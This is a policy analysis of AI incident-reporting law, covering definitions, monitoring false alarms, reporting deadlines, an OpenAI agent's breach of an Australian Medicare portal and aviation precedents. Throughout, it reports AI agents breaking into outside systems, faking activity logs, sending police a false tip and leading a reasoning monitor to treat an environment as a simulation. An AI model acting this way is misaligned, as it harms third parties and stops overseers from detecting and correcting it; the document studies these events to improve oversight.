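The table shows how the definitions apply to these events. In the EU column, only the entry for the Hugging Face breach reflects something a company is known to have done. The other EU entries are interpretations of the Code.

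| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May 2026 | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | No | Reuters reported it in September |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably; OpenAI notified EU authorities | No, according to Cal OES | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, then OpenAI identified its models |
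| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April 2026 | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | No | Anthropic published its review on 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems, January 2026 | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | No | Anthropic published a later assessment |
| Claude model submits 20 visa applications | Probably not | No | Anthropic disclosed the form submissions, and a State Department official gave the figures |
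| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip, July 2026 | Probably not | No | Anthropic and Philadelphia police disclosed it in October |

In every case, the public learned of the event from a victim, a developer or a journalist. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reporting threshold is so high, careful and careless companies alike will normally send the state no reports.

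These events are only part of the total. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He believes the true number is over 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells protection against such attacks.

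### Three proposals to widen the trigger

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses. Together with its recommendation on training, evaluation and internal use, this would extend the law to most of what went wrong in 2026. The brief also proposes independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases.

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed something much narrower, an amendment to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes this wording from a company post. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

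The proposal has merit because it addresses the monitoring gap that left Anthropic unaware of its own incidents, and the word "could" extends it to failed attempts. But the quoted passage requires only monitoring. No one would have to report what the monitoring found unless lawmakers also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. The passage also describes OpenAI's accident rather closely. It would not cover a model that deceives its developer without affecting an outsider, or the theft of OpenAI's weights.

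Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the breach of Hugging Face, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) records. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* carries his announcement, which lists these reportable incidents:

- models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
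- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

None of these requires an injury. A company would have to report stolen weights as soon as it learned of the theft, without first finding out what the thieves had done with them. However, the list includes capabilities as well as events, and a capability may emerge gradually over months of test results, so nobody could say exactly when the bill's seven-day reporting period began. The Department of Commerce would decide which models the law covers and develop the reporting thresholds, so much of the difficult drafting would come later.

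A fourth definition comes from the federal government's voluntary guidance of 16 October. Its central term is the "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this is an incident in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Hoefer notes that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

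The next table applies the three specific wordings to the 2026 events and to a hypothetical theft of model weights. It omits GovAI's proposal because the effect would depend on how lawmakers defined a near miss.

| Event | OpenAI's amendment | Moran's bill | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, if faking logs counts as evading oversight | Yes |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Yes | Doubtful | Probably, though the instructions set no limits on targets |
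| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably, if 20 unprocessed forms are "significant" |
| False police tip | No | No | Doubtful, because the model's job was to carry out tasks on websites |
| Outsider steals weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No, because no agent acted |

None of these proposals, including Moran's bill, had become binding law by early November. SB 53 still had its original scope when Mission Local examined it on 9 September, and GovAI was still describing gaps in the state and EU rules on 18 September. The federal guidance came closest to adopting them, since it covers control incidents and near misses, but it is not binding.

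After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force also told companies to disclose incidents immediately and said the process "is not optional". Its statement did not specify how officials would check compliance or what penalty companies would face for failing to report. According to Hoefer, the group later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report.

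### Near to what?

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) include near misses in their working definition of an incident, but they do not claim that the definition is ready for practical use. That caution is justified, because "near miss" has no meaning until a lawmaker specifies the harm that was nearly caused.

If California simply added the words "and near misses" to SB 53, a reportable near miss would be an event that almost caused a death, an injury or a catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, the breach of Hugging Face did not come close to any of these. So even if the state widened its law this way in response to that breach, it might not receive a report of the next one.

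The federal guidance avoids this problem by defining a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, rather than of a harm. This is a better reference point, but people still have to judge how close an event came. Only a spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, kept the false tip from reaching the detectives. One reviewer might call that a narrow escape, while another might see little risk, because police forces receive many worthless messages and install spam filters to stop them.

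Railways offer a way round this judgment. A train that passes a red signal has done something definite, whether or not another train was coming, so the operator can record it without estimating how close the train came to a collision. Lawmakers could likewise list boundaries that an AI system must not cross and treat any crossing as the event. Such a list might include these cases:

- A model reaches an outside system from an environment that the developer has designated as offline.
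- A model uses a password or access key that nobody gave it.
- A model alters or deletes the record of its own activity.
- A model continues to run after an authorised person has ordered it to stop.
- A copy of the weights leaves the developer's systems without permission.

Engineers could check each item against logs, and I expect two engineers would agree far more often than they would about "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach of Hugging Face involved the first three items, and Anthropic's intrusions involved at least the first. The visa applications would depend on what the developer had written down, because Anthropic deliberately allows internet access in some tests. The false tip would not be covered, because the developer itself had sent the model to random websites. That is a gap, because an agent can do harm without crossing any boundary.

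This approach also avoids asking why a model acted, a question on which Anthropic changed its answer. In July it considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning the faulty test setup was more to blame than the models' own tendencies. In its later assessment, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. If the duty had depended on the model's motives, the company might have given two answers about the same incident within a few months.

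The list's main weakness is that developers draw some of the boundaries themselves. A company that designates every test environment as online would never have to report an offline model reaching the internet. Lawmakers could set a minimum, for example by requiring isolation whenever a company tests a model's hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. That would also be a safety requirement, so the arguments against writing detailed safety rules too early would apply.

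### False alarms

Even with a perfect definition, developers would still have to find the events. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a day, and an agent crosses a boundary in 10 of them. An automated monitor catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the harmless sessions, or about 1,000. The safety team therefore receives about 1,009 flags a day, of which 9, or 0.9 per cent, are real.

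Harmless sessions outnumber real events by a million to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Catching more of the real events barely improves that ratio, so the developer has to reduce false alarms dramatically to make a flag informative.

| Assumption | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
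| Monitor catches all 10 events | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Real events are ten times as common | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| False alarms are ten times as rare | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| False alarms are a hundred times as rare | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If the law required a report for every alarm, this one developer would file about 368,000 a year, and more than 99 per cent of them would be false alarms. At 20 minutes a report, 42 officials would have to read for eight hours every day. The report about the stolen passwords would probably not be read in the week it was filed.

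Anthropic's searches show this difficulty in practice. After finding the fourth intrusion, the company scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed the flagged records in a second scan and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. The first scan therefore flagged 2.3 million records for each serious incident, though these were not false alarms like those in the invented example, because the scan was deliberately broad and looked for internet access, not misconduct.

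A reporting duty should therefore start when a person has reviewed the evidence and thinks it reasonably likely that a listed event occurred. The EU texts already use "reasonable likelihood" for the link between a system and a harm, and lawmakers could apply the same standard to the event itself. A raw flag with a 0.9 per cent chance of being real falls well short of that standard, but a flag that an engineer has checked against the server logs may well meet it.

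A company could exploit such a rule by leaving flags unread, because it would then never confirm anything. The law would therefore also have to require companies to review flags within a set time and record each decision. Automated review can help, but it can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

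### Shorter lists and other channels

There can also be many confirmed events. The hypothetical developer would still have 9 a day, or more than 3,000 a year, many of them minor. One solution is to require individual reports only for a short list of serious crossings and let companies report the rest voluntarily.

The federal guidance similarly tells organisations to meet their existing legal reporting duties and separately invites them to share details of control incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Aviation also has a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim give a good reason for keeping mandatory and voluntary reporting apart. A system for learning needs candid reports, while a system for holding companies to account may punish the people who write them. They found that systems with both goals are rare and suggest that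 separate systems may be necessary.

Companies with the most embarrassing records have the least reason to use a voluntary channel. Periodic totals would help. Every three months, a developer could report how many sessions it ran, how many its monitors flagged, how many flags staff reviewed and how many crossings they confirmed. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so they could send the totals with those summaries.

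The totals would have to include the share of flags each developer reviewed. Suppose one developer confirms 40 crossings after reviewing 95 per cent of its flags, and another confirms 2 after reviewing 5 per cent. If they publish only the crossings, the second developer looks twenty times safer. If they also publish the review rates, an official can see that the second developer left most of its flags unreviewed.

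Totals alone would also be inadequate, because the breach of Hugging Face would have appeared in them as a few hundred crossings, or possibly as one. A sensible combination would require companies to file an individual report whenever a model enters an outsider's systems without permission or a copy of the weights leaves the company, even if no one is hurt. Companies would include all other confirmed crossings in the totals and could add details voluntarily.

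The number of individual reports would be modest. If the Mitiga co-founder's figures are roughly right, about 15 of the cases that four companies disclosed over four months reached an outsider, and not all of those involved a break-in. Even if all 80 of his suspected cases were real and half reached an outsider, officials would receive about ten reports a month, which an agency should be able to read.

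### The case against widening

The 2026 incidents came out without a wider law. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts, allowed outsiders to investigate and notified officials. But OpenAI identified its models only after Hugging Face had gone public, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. When KQED reported on the breach in July, no other major developer had disclosed a similar failure, though KQED noted that this did not mean there had been none. Voluntary disclosure also lets a company set the limits of an investigation, as OpenAI did.

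A more worrying objection is that a wider duty could punish the companies that search hardest for incidents. Anthropic found three of its intrusions by reviewing old test records, and the fourth by scanning records that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. If every finding brings a filing, a headline and perhaps a lawsuit, the easiest response is to test less. A duty to monitor and review would reduce that temptation, as would legal protection for honest reports, but neither would remove it.

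Critics can also argue that it is too early for an exact list. Matias and Zhang (*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026) write that no standards exist for AI incidents and that transparency efforts will be unreliable without them. They also criticise the focus on the largest models, since thresholds based on computing power do not account for agents, and developers cannot easily observe incidents involving models that anyone can download. A longer list for frontier developers would leave those incidents unreported. These are good reasons to keep the list short and easy to amend, but weaker objections to covering break-ins and stolen weights, which people already know how to recognise.

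The benefits of a wider duty are the hardest part to establish. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, about two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses might have warned officials in time to act. Or it might have produced a vague note about odd network traffic, which an emergency agency with little experience of AI would have filed without acting on it. Nobody has shown which is more likely, and one breach is not enough evidence to settle it.

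## How fast a report must be made

Laws on frontier AI give developers from 24 hours to 15 days to report, though the AI Act itself sets no specific time limit. A developer can often delay the start of the reporting period by not looking for incidents.

### The deadlines

The first seven rows of the table cover AI developers. The last three are cybersecurity rules, included for comparison.

| Rule | Who reports | When the first report is due |
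|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice (EU, voluntary) | Signatory | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after becoming aware of its model's involvement |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developer | 15 days after discovering the incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Frontier developer | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
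| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Frontier developer | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran's bill) | Frontier developer | 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developer | 72 hours |
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Attacked organisation | 24 hours after becoming aware, then a fuller notice at 72 hours |
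| CIRCIA (US) | Attacked organisation | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an attack occurred |
| SEC rule (US) | Attacked company with publicly traded shares | Four business days after deciding that the attack matters to investors |

The Code's deadline depends on the kind of harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a signatory two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It seems odd that a company gets twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. The drafters' reason may have been that breaches spread faster, but the ten days are hard to defend that way. An intruder can move from one network to the next within hours, but a chatbot that has given one person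 fatal medical advice may give it to someone else the next day.

California's 24-hour deadline covers less than it appears to. In the text on Counsel Stack, it applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. The event must therefore already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and three of the four categories in that definition require that someone has already been harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights and announced an attack for the next day, neither the 24-hour nor the 15-day deadline would apply yet.

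New York and Illinois will soon make California's 15-day reporting deadline largely irrelevant. Both states follow California's definition of an incident, but a developer covered by all three laws will usually have to report within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois law, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also shortened their deadline, from 15 days in a discussion draft to 72 hours in the bill they introduced seven weeks later.

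Unlike the AI laws, the three cybersecurity rules bind the organisation that suffered the attack. These rules are NIS2, which covers services such as energy and hospitals; CIRCIA, a 2022 statute on American critical infrastructure; and the rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. The victim of an attack may notice the damage to its own systems, but an AI developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's network may not find out until it checks what the agent did.

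### What starts the clock

Suppose a lease requires tenants to report a leak within three days of discovering it. A tenant who never looks under the sink can let the floor rot for a year without breaking the lease. Shortening the limit to one day would change nothing for him, although a tenant who checks her pipes every week would have to report leaks sooner.

A reporting deadline could run from any of several points: when an agent does something it should not, when a monitor flags it, when an engineer reads the flag, when she comes to believe that the incident was real, or when the company's lawyers agree that the law covers it. Weeks can pass between any two of these steps, and the deadline limits only the time after the one the law chooses.

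New York changed what starts the reporting deadline while finishing the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, which gave developers 72 hours from having "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. A company controls when it makes a determination, so a cautious legal department could have postponed the deadline by asking for another review. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, also lets the deadline start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This second starting point depends on the evidence the company holds, whatever its lawyers have decided.

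However, the law joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't add "whichever comes first". A company that had strong evidence for a month before reporting could argue that it met one of the two deadlines, as long as it reported within 72 hours of its formal determination. The legislature surely didn't intend this. Illinois avoids the problem because its deadline runs only from facts that support a reasonable belief, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

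California's word, "discovering", is vaguer because it could mean either noticing the event or recognising that it is a critical safety incident. The Code's deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its own model was involved, which suits a company that first reads about the harm in a newspaper and only later connects it to its model.

The SEC's four business days start when a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors. Public companies must disclose only incidents they determine to be material, as CNA, a Singapore news outlet, explained in September 2026. To keep companies from postponing the deadline by putting off this decision, the SEC requires them to make it without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so the fixed deadline follows a flexible one.

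Counting the deadline from the event itself would be a mistake, even though it would avoid all these questions. A developer that searched its old records and found an intrusion from the previous spring would already have missed the deadline, so the safest course would be not to search. OpenAI and Anthropic both found old incidents by searching their records after the Hugging Face incident.

American law on health data handles this better by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by ignoring its alarms. This closes the loophole but makes the deadline less clear, because people can disagree about what diligence requires. A second deadline, for reviewing flags, would be more exact. If a developer had seven days to review each serious flag and 72 hours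 to report what it confirmed, a report would be due at most ten days after the flag. Neither approach helps if the monitor never raises a flag.

### The Medicare portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of a breach in June 2026, when the company was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

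Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **19 June, between about 4 and 5 am:** the agent enters the portal. In California it was still 18 June, the date that many accounts give.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
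- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** the agency's staff find the email in a routine check of a public inbox.

OpenAI started that review only because of the Hugging Face breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts".

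The next table shows when the first report would have been due, in Australian dates, counting from three starting moments. It assumes that each law or bill was in force and covered the event, which is generous to most of them. California's definition would almost certainly exclude the breach because nobody was hurt, though the Code would probably count it as a cybersecurity breach.

| Deadline | Clock starts at the breach (19 June) | Clock starts at OpenAI's internal record (12 August) | Clock starts when OpenAI has finished checking (10 September at the latest) |
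|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act) | 22 June | 15 August | 13 September |
| 5 days (Code, cybersecurity breach) | 24 June | 17 August | 15 September |
| 7 days (Moran's bill) | 26 June | 19 August | 17 September |
| 15 days (SB 53) | 4 July | 27 August | 25 September |

If the clock started on 12 August, a report on 10 September would have missed every deadline, by 14 days under SB 53 and by 26 days under the 72-hour rules. If it started once OpenAI had satisfied itself about the facts, the same report would have been days early under every rule. Moving from the second starting moment to the third makes the deadline in any row 29 days later, while the strictest and most lenient deadlines in any column are only 12 days apart.

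Which column applies depends on the wording of each law. Under Illinois's reasonable-belief standard, the middle column most naturally applies, because a security team that has written up an incident presumably believes that it happened. Under Hochul's original wording, a developer could have argued for the last column. California's "discovering" falls somewhere between the two. Article 55 gives no date, so a provider outside the Code could have argued that a month of checking was not "undue" delay.

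None of these starting moments would have changed the longest wait, the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of 12 August. The email came 83 days after the breach. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to three would have shortened that time by 12 days, but a monitor that caught the agent on the first day could have removed most of the 54. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review, but no outsider appears to have tested that claim.

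A deadline for the victim would not have helped either, because Services Australia did not know of the breach until it read OpenAI's email. Even under a rule like NIS2, it would have had nothing to report for 84 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

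The review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia. It told the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. Under the Code, a signatory may include similar incidents in its report on the first one if it meets the first one's deadline. A single report by 17 August could have covered all four, but it would have gone to officials in Brussels, and none of the laws in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

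### Early notices and fuller accounts

A company that reports quickly will get some things wrong, but if it waits until it is sure, everybody else goes uninformed in the meantime. Under staged reporting, the company sends a short notice early and a fuller account afterwards, much as a babysitter who finds a child with a bad rash phones the parents straight away and tells them later what the doctor said.

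NIS2 has the clearest reporting stages. Within 24 hours, an organisation must send a first notice, mainly to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. It must send a first assessment within 72 hours and a final report within one month after that.

The Code also stages its reporting, but its first report must contain much more. Signatories must give the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, their response and any action they recommend to the authorities. This is hard to assemble in two days during a power outage. The Code makes it feasible by asking only for what the company knows and letting it record which items it lacks. Signatories must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis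 within 60 days of its resolution. In the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have owed a first report by 17 August and an update by 14 September.

SB 53 requires only one report, with four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement describing the incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Illinois requires the same items, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This list is short enough for an early notice. In California, however, a developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to, so it can file a vague statement on day 15 and never explain what went wrong.

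The main argument for waiting is accuracy. An early report may alarm officials over nothing, or embarrass a company that turns out to have done no harm. Suppose a developer investigates 20 suspected incidents a year, of which 5 are real. Its staff can rule out 10 of the false ones within 3 days and all 15 within 15 days. A 72-hour deadline then produces 10 reports, 5 of them mistaken, while a 15-day deadline produces 5, all correct. With the shorter deadline, officials receive 5 unnecessary reports a year but hear about each real incident 12 days sooner. That is worthwhile if a company can withdraw a mistaken report without much trouble, but not if every withdrawal attracts press coverage.

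In the Medicare case, waiting did not make the first report accurate. OpenAI's email of 10 September, sent after 29 days of checking and quoted by Information Age, stated that the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). Its public statement at the end of September included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A security team needs this information to decide whether to change its passwords.

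The delay also meant that anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it during the month when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not. The email described a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password, and Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for the agency to start the repair.

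OpenAI now accepts the case for early reporting. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and supported mandatory reporting of breaches (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have notified the government within days. Orr had an incentive to criticise a competitor, but Anthropic's record gives him some support, since it notified the organisations its own models had entered four days after it began its review in July.

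Early notices are useful only if somebody reads them. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message sat there for nearly 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email. A 24-hour deadline would be pointless if staff checked the mailbox only once a day. California requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism, which should prevent this for ordinary reports. In an emergency, however, the developer has 24 hours to work out for itself which law enforcement or public safety agency is the appropriate one.

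### Is there a right number?

Once the starting moment is settled, a deadline such as 72 hours is about as clear a trigger as a law can contain, because anyone can count the hours. "Without undue delay" and the White House's demand for immediate disclosure are not this clear on their own, though both do tell a company to hurry.

Deadlines are hard to check because nobody outside the company knows when the clock started. SB 53 and SB 315 require a report to give the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it. The Code's longer list also omits the discovery date. An official at Cal OES could read a complete report and still not know whether it came 3 days or 300 days after discovery. In the Medicare case, the date of 12 August became widely known only because a senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages of correspondence. Lawmakers or agencies could fix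 this by adding three dates to the form: when a monitor or a person first flagged the event, when staff reviewed it, and when the company concluded that it was reportable. A dishonest company could still lie about these dates, but it would have to alter its internal records to match.

Very little evidence supports any particular deadline. The Code's 2, 10 and 15 days match the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which allows 2 days for serious threats to public health, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious incidents. Seventy-two hours is how long EU data protection law gives a company to report a leak of personal data to a regulator. Drafters of AI laws probably borrowed these figures. That is a sensible start, but a deadline that suits the maker of a faulty insulin pump may not suit a company searching millions of agent logs.

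The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Claude model that published a malicious package did their damage within hours, so officials could not have stopped them even under a 24-hour reporting deadline. A prompt report can still help victims repair the damage, warn others about the same weakness and preserve logs before a company overwrites them. Repairs and warnings are urgent, but a good explanation of why the model misbehaved can wait for weeks, which favours reporting in two stages over a single deadline.

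A mistake in the exact number is also fairly easy to correct. Officials can extend a 72-hour limit if it produces thin notices, or shorten a five-day limit if it proves too long. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors changed their number within seven weeks. Amending a law already in force usually takes longer, so it would help to let an agency adjust the number without a new statute. A badly chosen starting point for the deadline does more damage, because a company could withhold a report for months without breaking the law, and officials would have no late report to alert them to the problem.

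Officials could gather the missing evidence cheaply. If every report included the three dates, Cal OES and the AI Office could measure how long each stage takes, how often a first notice turns out to be wrong, and whether a notice on day 3 is any less accurate than one on day 15. The Medicare email is a single case, but it still contained a mistake about credentials on day 29, so it gives little support for waiting.

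## How aviation reporting works, and what carries over to AI

People who propose a reporting system for AI often take aviation as their model. Wei and Heim found that proponents most often cite the voluntary programmes of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. But airlines also have a legal duty to report accidents and certain incidents, and a separate agency investigates the worst cases.

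### Accidents and listed incidents

Aviation calls an event that causes harm an accident and one that nearly causes harm an incident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which describes the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them first.

In the United States, Part 830 of the federal transport regulations sets the reporting duty. An accident is an event, at any time from boarding for a flight until everyone has left the aircraft, in which somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. The rule defines a serious injury by facts that a hospital records, such as a stay of more than 48 hours or most kinds of broken bone. The aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board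 (NTSB), the agency that investigates transport accidents. It must do the same for a list of serious incidents, which includes these:

- a fire in flight
- a failure of the flight control system
- an illness or injury that stops a required crew member from doing their job
- a complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

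None of these items requires an injury, and a pilot can tell from the cockpit whether one has happened. The rule specifies that flickering displays do not count as a loss of information.

A few items do need judgment. A collision warning is reportable only if the crew had to obey it to avert a substantial risk of collision. This test resembles California's "materially increased catastrophic risk" but is much easier to apply. Investigators can work out from radar data how close two aircraft came, but no comparable data exists for catastrophic risk.

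Most events require little paperwork. After an accident, the operator has ten days to file a full written report, but after a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and its own records until investigators take over. A similar duty to keep the logs of an AI agent's run would be easy to write and take little effort to follow, and it would be useful even before anyone knows whether the event is reportable.

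The EU's system, set out in Regulation 376/2014, is broader. A separate 2015 European Commission regulation lists the reportable events in detail, with annexes for flight operations, technical faults, air traffic control, airports and light aircraft. Individuals, including captains, maintenance engineers and air traffic controllers, must also report events within 72 hours, and their employer then has up to 72 hours to tell the national authority. An employer that finds a safety risk must generally send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and final results within three months.

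Reports from different countries can be usefully combined only if they describe events in the same way. EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management*, a set of slides from the EU's aviation safety agency, describes how agency staff code each report using a standard international vocabulary, pass it to experts and store it in a shared European repository. According to the slides, the agency has sent 45,220 occurrences there. The standard vocabulary lets an analyst compare a wrong-runway landing in Portugal with one in Finland. AI has no agreed vocabulary. Sidhu and colleagues add that categories based on technology become outdated, since most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

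### Investigators who cannot punish

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the global rules for investigations in Annex 13 to the treaty that governs international aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and the investigating authority must be independent.

The NTSB publishes its findings and sends recommendations, many of them to the FAA, but it can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or rewrite a safety rule. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. Investigators in the same department would have found it awkward to conclude that the FAA had helped cause a crash. Under American law, the NTSB's conclusions about an accident also can't be used in lawsuits for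 damages, so an airline has less to fear from helping the investigators.

Airlines and manufacturers take part in NTSB investigations because they know the aircraft best. Wei and Heim report that the board's lack of regulatory power, its openness to outside experts and its distance from politics have made investigations more collaborative, and that companies join partly to get access to the information. The drawback is that a manufacturer helps investigate its own product. The board limits this conflict of interest by writing the conclusions itself.

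### Reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

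The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of it because the agency receiving their reports could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to receive the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating under NASA in 1976.

Anyone from pilots to ground crew can report a close call, a hazard or their own violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Hooey (2021), a presentation by the system's director titled *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, put the total at more than 1.8 million reports and the current rate at about 100,000 a year. The average over 45 years is only 40,000 a year, so reporting took a long time to reach its current rate.

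Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace. She sends NASA a form, and NASA returns the part that bears her name with a date stamp. Analysts read the report, sometimes phone her for details, and remove anything that could identify her before adding the account to a database. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, she can produce the stamped slip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if these conditions hold:

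- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it did not reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known of it.

A separate rule bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

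Unlike the deadlines in the AI laws, the ten-day limit gives a pilot no reason to argue about when the clock started, because she loses a benefit if she misses it. A developer with 72 hours to report does have reason to argue, since reporting gains it nothing except avoiding a penalty.

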